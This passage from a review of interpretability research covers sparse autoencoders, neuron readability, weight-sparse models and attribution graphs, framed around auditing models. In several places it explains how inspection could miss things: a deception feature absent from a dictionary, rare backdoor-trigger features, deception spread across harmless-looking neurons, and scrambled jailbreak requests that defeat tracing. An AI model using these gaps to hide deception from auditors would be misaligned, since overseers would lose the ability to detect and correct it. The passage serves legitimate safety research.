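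Similarly, Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the error of increasingly large dictionaries and found that the curves fitted much better if they included an error that no increase in size would remove. They suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or some unstructured noise. In either case, a sum of sparse directions could not fully describe the activations, however many directions it included.

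Attempts to reduce the error have had mixed results. Engels and colleagues searched more thoroughly for the sparse code, but this barely reduced the part of the error they could not predict linearly. Using the outputs of an autoencoder in an earlier layer helped more. For a few of the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues added a short final stage of training that penalises changes in the language model's predictions. This stage targets the errors that affect the model's output, but it does not show which features were missing.

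### Concepts without a feature

Templeton and colleagues also looked for features representing concepts that the model knew. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. The researchers gave the model the name of each borough, took the five most active features on the last token, and had an AI system describe them. A human then judged whether any description was specific to that borough. Even in the dictionary with 34 million features, they found a feature for only about 60% of the boroughs.

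Whether a concept has its own feature depends largely on how common it is. The researchers looked for features for 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and compared the results with how often the words appear in text like the training data. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. With 12 million live features, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live features for an even chance.

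This test could make the dictionaries look less complete than they are. The reconstruction can retain a concept that has no feature of its own, because several broader features can identify it together. For example, "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. But an auditor reading the list would find no entry for New York City, and would have to know which combinations to look for. The rare concepts that lack their own feature could include the kind of "unknown unknowns" that Elhage and colleagues hoped a full list would reveal.

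### Splitting and absorption

Enlarging a dictionary adds new features and also divides existing ones. Bricken and colleagues call this division feature splitting. Their smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a "San Francisco" feature in the smallest dictionary became two features in the next and eleven in the largest. Other features, such as a group about earthquakes, had no counterpart in the smallest dictionary.

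Bricken and colleagues thought splitting might be harmless. They conjectured that there is an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarises each cluster with a broader feature. In that case, choosing a dictionary size would mean choosing a level of detail. But the splits in their data did not form a tree, because features could both divide and merge from one dictionary to the next.

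Later evidence makes the ideal set look less likely. Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that autoencoder features are not "canonical" units of analysis, the units that every adequate analysis would arrive at. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) summarises Leask and colleagues' evidence that features vary with dictionary size and that features from different dictionaries can be merged. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes how a second autoencoder, trained on the features of the first, can split them into more specific ones.

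The training loss can't be used to determine the right dictionary size, because a dictionary could have an excellent loss and still explain nothing. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct any activation perfectly with a single active feature, by having a direction for every possible activation.

A related problem is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. A dictionary might contain both a general feature, "starts with the letter L", and a specific one for the token "lion". The general feature often stays at zero on "lion", even though it applies. The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose the activations for "lion" are the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the first letter and one for the animal. Two separate features reconstruct this sum with a total strength, and so an L1 penalty, of 2. One feature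 that points along the sum reconstructs it equally well with a penalty of only 1.41. Training therefore favours a "lion" feature that includes the information about the letter.

Absorption makes a feature less reliable as a detector. The texts that activate "starts with L" would all support its label, so reading them would not reveal the words starting with L that it misses. A feature labelled "deception" could similarly miss a common type of deception if that type had its own feature.

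The Gemma Scope 2 team used a version of the Matryoshka loss to address absorption. It requires the first features in the dictionary to reconstruct the activations on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. The early features must stay general because they cannot rely on later, more specific ones. Google DeepMind claims only that the method reduces absorption.

### A different seed, a different dictionary

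If a model had a unique set of features and autoencoders could find it, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should agree. Paulo and Belrose tested this on Pythia 160M, a small open model. They trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions, 0 perpendicular ones).

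Only 42% of the features were shared between runs. For a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features slowly. With nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single dictionary therefore misses interpretable features that another run would have found.

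The overlap grew with longer training and shrank as the dictionaries got larger. If it keeps shrinking with size, dictionaries with millions of features would agree even less, though the experiments only tested much smaller ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not a universal list of the features a model uses.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. This is higher than in the earlier study, but the two studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoder directions to match. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing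 in at most 5%.

Removing unstable features harmed the model's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for their being active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to fragments of words, punctuation and capital letters. These findings are more reassuring about the average input than about safety, because a feature that detects a secret trigger phrase would also be rare, tied to particular strings of characters, and unimportant to the average prediction.

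Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable features come from parts of the activation space that are found in every run but divided up differently. They tested this with invented features, much as Elhage and colleagues had done. Of 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in the same plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost every time, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the plane's estimated position was similar across runs. A concept that needs two dimensions, such as the circle of weekdays, could cause the same problem in a real model, because separate directions can cover a plane in many equally good ways.

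In GPT-2, the unstable features of one run occupied much the same region as those of another. But the region's effective dimension was about 60% of that of the whole space, so it locates the missing features only loosely. The researchers also acknowledge that their experiment with invented features shows one possible cause of instability but does not prove that it explains every unstable feature.

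Stability depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. The table gives results from Gerasimov and colleagues for four types, each with 16,384 features and about 60 active on each token. The hierarchical version of TopK works on a similar principle to the Matryoshka loss.

| Type of autoencoder | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
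| Hierarchical TopK | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The designs that reconstruct activations best agree least from run to run. More training does not solve the problem, because the unstable share of the TopK dictionaries levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. It did help to pool the features from several runs, remove near-duplicates, keep the features that reappeared most often, and briefly train the resulting dictionary. This dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had few unstable features. But the method chooses features that the runs agree on, so it improves reliability more than completeness. The brief training also made some features less stable, a hint that the unstable directions are useful for reconstruction.

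### Dictionaries for untrained networks

A more basic worry is that an autoencoder might find sensible features even in a network that has learned nothing, because text has a great deal of structure and random weights preserve some of it. Bricken and colleagues tested this in 2023 by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model and training an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". The others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, and the researchers could not make much sense of them. They concluded that the trained model had a richer structure than the text alone could explain.

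Heap and colleagues challenged this kind of reassurance in 2025 by training autoencoders on transformers with random weights. They had AI systems describe the features, which received standard automatic scores similar to those of features from trained models. The scores measure how well a description predicts which texts activate a feature. A feature that responds to every occurrence of one word gets a high score, even if the network does not use that feature.

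Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. Descriptions of the random copy's features could again score highly, but few of those features reappeared from one run to the next, while the trained model had a large stable set. Agreement between runs can therefore reveal a difference that doesn't show up in automatic descriptions. Another check is to change a feature and see whether the output changes as the feature's label suggests. Bricken and colleagues stressed this check because training the autoencoder doesn't use the model's output, so a sensible effect on the output must come from the model.

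### How complete is the list?

Sparse autoencoders are not close to providing a complete list of a large language model's features. The 12 million live features from Claude 3 Sonnet are about 1% of Amodei's figure of a billion concepts, and they come from a single layer. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short". They expected that finding every feature in every layer with their methods would take much more computing than training the model had. Gao and colleagues made dictionaries more efficient by nearly eliminating dead features, but larger models in the GPT-4 family still needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

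Nobody would know when a list of a model's features was complete. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of the total number of features and were unsure whether it made sense to ask for all of them. Feature splitting and the differences between training runs with different random seeds give some reason for that doubt. There may be many lists that describe the same activations about equally well, rather than a single one. A list of regions, which could be single directions, planes or larger subspaces, might be more reproducible, but nobody has yet compiled one for a large model.

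Partial lists of features are still an advance over neurons. They contain millions of features that people can mostly interpret, and the features that matter most for prediction tend to recur across training runs. Researchers can use these lists to search for the causes of a behaviour they have already noticed. But a partial list can't support the claim that Elhage and colleagues wanted to make, that a model has no deception feature in a particular circuit. An auditor who finds no such feature in one dictionary might find it in another trained with only the random seed changed.

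## Can a model's own neurons and weights be read directly?

A model has a known number of neurons, and unlike the features in a dictionary, they stay the same when someone repeats the analysis with a different random seed. Researchers turned away from neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things, which the superposition hypothesis gave them reason to expect. In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that he and others had misread the evidence.

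### The car and the dogs

One circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1 strongly influenced the idea that networks store unrelated things together. In 2019, Cammarata and Olah found a car detector whose signal seemed to spread over a group of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing "car" as a pattern across those neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. They published the circuit in 2020 as their example of superposition.

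Storing a feature this way is useful only if something in the network reads it. Cammarata now says that nothing reads that combination of neurons, and he regards the circuit as ordinary generalization and composition. He never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no published one. Another famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article about the essay, he now thinks it detects a V shape they share.

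Cammarata also investigated why almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later architectural improvements meant to help deep layers learn, and found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger version had a neuron for each kind. These versions did not contain the most arbitrary mixtures, as they should if a shortage of neurons forces unrelated features together.

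These results show that a layer can look thoroughly mixed for reasons other than superposition, but they don't show that the original InceptionV1 had no superposition. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes sparse autoencoders trained on the early layers, which were thought to be free of such mixing. The autoencoders found additional curve detectors that were not apparent from individual neurons, and they split some polysemantic neurons into more specific features. A language model may also have a greater shortage of neurons than an image classifier with a thousand categories, because it needs to represent far more concepts.

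### Neurons with one main job

In most recent language models, each neuron has two sets of incoming weights, g and u, and computes

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the neuron's input from the residual stream and SiLU is a smooth relative of the ReLU. The first factor works as a gate, because it stays near zero unless g · x is positive. The second factor can have either sign, so the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata counts these as two "poles" of the neuron and assesses them separately. The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed direction.

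In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles do mainly one thing, though many also respond a little to related things. About 7% combine two related jobs, and he cannot yet explain the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The two projects used different models, tools and standards, so the increase doesn't measure how much more readable neurons have become.

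Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might call it polysemantic.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job, such as whether similar idioms in two languages are one job or two. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, so including weak activations makes its job look broader. In small samples restricted to strong activations, he puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures at about 97%.

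The second choice is the more troubling, because people can find a connection between almost any two things if they look hard enough. Watching a neuron grow during training guards against this, but that isn't possible in an audit of a finished model. A fairer test would show judges pairs of texts without telling them which pairs activate the same neuron and which activate different ones. If the judges rated the same-neuron pairs as much more closely related, the jobs would be more than stories invented afterwards. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, similarly want researchers throughout the field to test findings against explicit alternative hypotheses, because many interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

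Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and 3.3 million poles (two per neuron), so the unexplained 2–4% still amounts to 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

Other researchers were divided. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) adds that Nanda thinks the claim stretches the word "readable" too far. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. His figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because someone can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how the model combines them to answer a question.

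### Testing descriptions of neurons

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire published more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), a study of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they kept only the strongest 7.8% of the expert neurons' activations on each forward pass and set the rest to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a language model's loss was proportional to its training compute to the power −0.05. By that relationship, a loss 2.9% higher is roughly what the model would have if it were trained with a little over half the compute. The weak activations therefore have a limited but real effect on the average prediction, and they may have large effects on rare inputs that don't show up in the average.

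The researchers then traced which earlier neurons made a given neuron fire and which later ones used its output. They grouped these patterns into "modes", each corresponding to a distinct job. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For example, one neuron's main mode was for Colorado, but it also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, which is a more modest position than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

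AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. The researchers tested these descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95% accurate at telling passages that activated the neuron from random text.
- A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token where it should be strongly active. Substituting these estimates for the real values recovered 73% of the restorable damage that came from removing the neuron.
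- A model wrote new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is easy, because a random passage rarely resembles the texts that activate a specialized neuron. A harder version would use passages on similar topics, such as Utah for the Colorado neuron. The test also doesn't show how well a judge could use the description to detect the neuron firing when it fires rarely. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage in a thousand, and the judge misses 5% of those passages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 5,000.

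The other two tests are more convincing. In the simulation, a description has to predict how strongly a neuron fires, not just whether it fires, and is scored using the model's own predictions. In the other test, writing text that activates the neuron more strongly than anything in the corpus shows that the description captures something that drives the neuron. Neither test would reveal a rare function of the neuron that the description omits.

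All these results also depend on which texts the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists harder cases, including patterns the model must learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, tokens that make models malfunction, and prompts written to get past safeguards. The post also proposes that an explanation should, at minimum, predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Most safety problems would come from unusual inputs like these, so a good score on ordinary text is not much reassurance.

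Goodfire sells interpretability products and benefits if customers believe that models are readable. But it used to promote the approach that Cammarata now rejects. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* relied on sparse autoencoders, and in *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital's podcast introduced Goodfire's founder as someone whose team had disentangled superposition. Cammarata is therefore not defending the company's earlier methods. Goodfire's commercial interest is still a good reason to want evidence from elsewhere, and some exists.

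### How many neurons does each prediction need?

Some of the outside evidence predates the essay. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. They used this result to trace circuits between neurons without a dictionary of features.

An outside test of Goodfire's sparsity figure was less favourable. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep. Within each family of standard models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed for each token still rose:

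| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so it needs an average of about 4,600 neurons per layer on each token. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries used fewer than 300 features per token for a single layer, but they lost much more of the information. Accounting for everything Gemma does on one token would mean reading hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each one were perfectly clear. The result doesn't contradict Arora and colleagues, because a circuit for one behaviour can be small even if the model is doing many other things.

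Goodfire's own model also looks less sparse when more of its neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left the "shared expert", a block of neurons that runs on every token, untouched. When inneratom-ai included this block in the count, the share of active neurons kept was about 18% rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more specialized than they are. A router decides which blocks process each token, so the neurons in a block receive only some of the tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent specialization in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens. Nobody has yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of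 block depends much less on the token.

### What a neuron writes

A neuron can respond to seemingly unrelated texts for a single reason. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it adds "John" to the residual stream. An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name.

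Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read what a neuron adds. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output would change if each activation changed slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in text to translate a direction in the middle of the model into the tokens it promotes. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

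This bears on the toy model of computation. In the absolute-value experiment, shared neurons wrote to the outputs of unrelated features whenever they fired, and other neurons corrected the errors. If language models relied heavily on this kind of sharing, neurons with two unrelated contributions should be common. However, this evidence depends on the accuracy of the lens. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some text positions add very noisy values to the average. Because the lens produces tokens, it could also miss a contribution that no word expresses well.

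Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning if they move it to most other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Even without superposition, a model could store more facts than it has neurons if each fact depended on a different combination of neurons for general concepts. A thousand such neurons can form about half a million pairs.

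In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. Neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Compression in the residual stream

A model could have readable neurons and still use superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that typical models compress features in the residual stream but not in their neurons. She limits this claim to well-trained models near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity would not need to compress features.

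Her strongest argument is that overlap between features is hard to avoid in the residual stream, whereas the neurons have much more room. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons across its 32 layers, and they all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, which works out to 112 neurons per dimension.

Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors is probably not worth the neurons it would take. This fits mathematical results showing that a network can store far more features than it can compute with. But the argument is about what training ought to favour, and in some toy experiments training did produce shared neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) takes the opposing view that neurons are polysemantic, though it agrees with Linsefors that the residual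 stream is crowded.

### Training models with sparse weights

A more radical option is to train a model whose parts are readable from the start. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, in which they forced most of a language model's weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections. Spreading a feature over many neurons takes many connections, so superposition is difficult for such a model.

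Sparse weights also make the individual entries of the residual stream meaningful. The stream's axes are arbitrary in an ordinary transformer, but rotating them in a weight-sparse model would make zero weights nonzero, so training favors some axes over others.

The researchers tested the models on simple tasks in Python code and, for each task, removed as many parts as they could while the model could still do it. In one task, the model had to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detected quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguished single from double marks. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, used the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the text. The circuits, meaning the parts that remained for each task, were on average about 16 times smaller than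 those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

At a fixed size, making the weights sparser made the model less capable. Larger models offered a better trade-off, but the researchers could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits interpretable. They estimated that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, so no company is likely to build a leading model this way. The method could still help if researchers can connect a small sparse model to an ordinary one and use it as a guide to the ordinary model, but their results on this were preliminary.

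### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition keeps the ordinary model, as sparse autoencoders do, but splits up its weights instead of its activations. Braun and colleagues introduced a version in 2025, in the same paper as the disputed network with 50 neurons and 100 features. It was expensive to run and sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published a cheaper method later that year, called stochastic parameter decomposition. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

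W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction, v, from its input and writes one direction, u, to its output. A second network estimates how important each piece is on a given input, from 0 (it can be removed) to 1 (it is essential). During training, the method randomly weakens pieces, and the lower a piece's estimated importance, the more it may be weakened. The loss rises if this changes the model's output or if too many pieces count as important. The result should be a set of pieces, only a few of which matter on any one input.

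The pentagon from the toy model shows the potential advantage of reading weights. When A and C are both active, the activations point along B, and a sparse autoencoder tends to attribute them to B alone. But the matrix W that produces those activations has a separate column for each feature. Removing B's column changes nothing on this input, whereas removing A's or C's does, so the weights can be used to identify A and C as the active features. This works because A and C are still separate in the input to W. In a later layer of a real model, the input would be a residual stream in which features already overlap, and the ambiguity could return.

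Goodfire has since developed another version, VPD, and applied it to a language model. According to Linsefors, it found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons, and this is one of her reasons for doubting that neurons are in superposition. If a layer computed with many more features than it had neurons, we would expect VPD to find more components than neurons. But the count could be too low if VPD misses components that matter only on rare inputs.

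A neuron's incoming weights already form a piece of this kind, since they read one direction and write to one neuron. If Cammarata is right, the neurons should be a good decomposition before anyone trains a method to find one. Finding independently that a model's components match its neurons would be better evidence for this than a higher score for descriptions of neurons.

### Consequences for the original argument

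If most neurons have one describable function, people can study much of a model without first separating its features. A complete list of these functions also becomes practical. An auditor spending ten seconds on each of Qwen3-32B's 3.3 million poles would finish in about three years of eight-hour days and would know when the list was complete. At the same pace, a billion features would take about 950 years.

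Even a complete list of readable neurons could miss deception, because a model could represent it through a combination of neurons that each look harmless. Qwen3-32B has more than a trillion possible pairs of neurons, so nobody could check even the pairs one by one. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata himself considers it an open question how much combinations matter. Such a list would support the claim that no single neuron detects deception, which is weaker than the claim Elhage and colleagues hoped to make.

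If Linsefors is right that the compression is in the residual stream, the case for transparency improves more than the case for control. Auditors could read the neurons, but editing one would still change the shared stream and affect other neurons wherever directions overlap. Weight-sparse models could avoid this problem if someone made them competitive, which would also vindicate the idea of training models to avoid superposition. With parameter decomposition, auditors would list the operations a model performs instead of the features it represents. They could then test whether a behaviour depends on an operation by removing it, though only on the inputs they tried.

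The original argument would still mostly hold if the weak activations, rare modes and unexplained neurons turned out to account for the behaviour that auditors care about. The published tests can't rule this out, because they mostly measure strong activations and average loss. Even so, their results are a good reason to examine the neurons before training a dictionary, particularly when investigators already know which behaviour they want to explain.

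## Can features be joined into an account of how a model computes?

Researchers can know what a feature or neuron responds to without knowing how the model uses it. A feature for Texas might help the model answer a question about state capitals, or it might be active only because the prompt mentions Dallas. To tell the difference, researchers need to trace the connections between features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for doing this one prompt at a time. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

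### A readable substitute for the model

Computations are hard to trace through an MLP block because a neuron's response to one input depends on all its other inputs. The researchers therefore trained a cross-layer transcoder and substituted it for the MLP blocks to form a "replacement model". Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

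Cross-layer transcoders, which let features write to several layers, make the explanations shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain in which Copenhagen features activated more Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this chain to features in the first layer. The shorter explanation is easier to read, but it can hide steps that the original model takes.

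The replacement model is not accurate enough to use on its own. For an 18-layer model, it chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts, which excluded the tokens that the original predicted most confidently. The researchers therefore adjust it for each prompt. They add an error term at each layer and token to correct what the transcoder gets wrong, and they reuse the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from earlier ones. The adjusted model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but it may compute that output differently.

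Once the researchers have also fixed the model's normalization factors, every direct effect of one feature on another is linear:

contribution of s to t = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of feature s, and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to feature t on this prompt. If s has an activation of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to t, it contributes 2 to t's input. The total input to t is the sum of all such contributions. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the likely outputs. Error terms have no incoming connections, so the graph cannot show what produced them.

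Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the connections and scale those entering each node to add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its connections, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all the paths between them. If M is the table of scaled connections, this total comes from

M + M² + M³ + …

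where each power covers paths one step longer. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes can remain, and the researchers group similar features by hand to get a diagram that people can follow.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues traced the Dallas example that Amodei describes. Claude completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorized this answer, or it might have worked out the state first. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while "capital" features activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both groups led to "say Austin" features. "Dallas" also connected directly to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

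Since the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original. They forced one group of features at a time to a negative multiple of its usual activation:

| Suppressed group | Effect on other features | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" weakened, "say a capital" barely changed | Other state capitals |
| "Capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" weakened, "Texas" barely changed | Not detailed here |
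| "Say a capital" | "Say Austin" weakened | Words that are not capitals |

The researchers then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps needed stronger edits when the new place was not a US state. These experiments are good evidence that the Texas step affects the answer, but they don't show how much the model relies on that step rather than on the shortcut.

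The method also revealed a step that is not visible in the output. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like" in the middle of the line, which set up a comparison to a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the second line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have missed the others, or the model may not always plan.

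### How often the graphs explain something

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from these successes, and even they describe only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Some graphs fail because the transcoder lacks the right features. In one test, a user asked for malware in a message with scrambled letters and capitals, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal. Attackers use disguised requests like this one, so the method can fail on inputs that matter for safety.

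A graph also leaves out inactive features, though their inactivity can explain an answer. Claude has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model made something up, a researcher may need to know why its "can't answer" features were off.

Other problems come from the features themselves. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Feature labels can also be wrong, even for simple tasks. The researchers could check addition features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found mistakes in labels they had based on ordinary text. They had labeled a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5. They expected such mistakes to be worse for features with less exact meanings, such as features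 related to refusal.

The intervention tests are also fairly coarse. The graphs' predictions of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, where 1 would be a perfect match. One layer after an edit, the replacement model and the original had changed in similar ways, but they diverged more in later layers. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that examining a model with this method and finding no problem would be only weak evidence that the model is safe.

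### Explaining attention

The largest omission is attention. Because the researchers fix the attention patterns, a graph can show what information moved between two tokens but not why it moved. For example, if "Aunt" appears again after a story mentions "Aunt Sally", Claude predicts "Sally". The original graph traced this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but didn't explain why the model attended to that word.

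Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. An attention head scores each earlier token by comparing it with the current one. If x and y are the residual streams at the two tokens, the score is

xᵀQy

where Q is a fixed table of weights for that head. Suppose x is a sum of features with strengths fᵢ and directions dᵢ, and y is a sum with strengths gⱼ and directions dⱼ. The score is then approximately

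Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢᵀQdⱼ)

Each term measures how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score. In the "Sally" example, the important heads responded to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from these heads' input at "Sally", the model predicted generic names for aunts instead.

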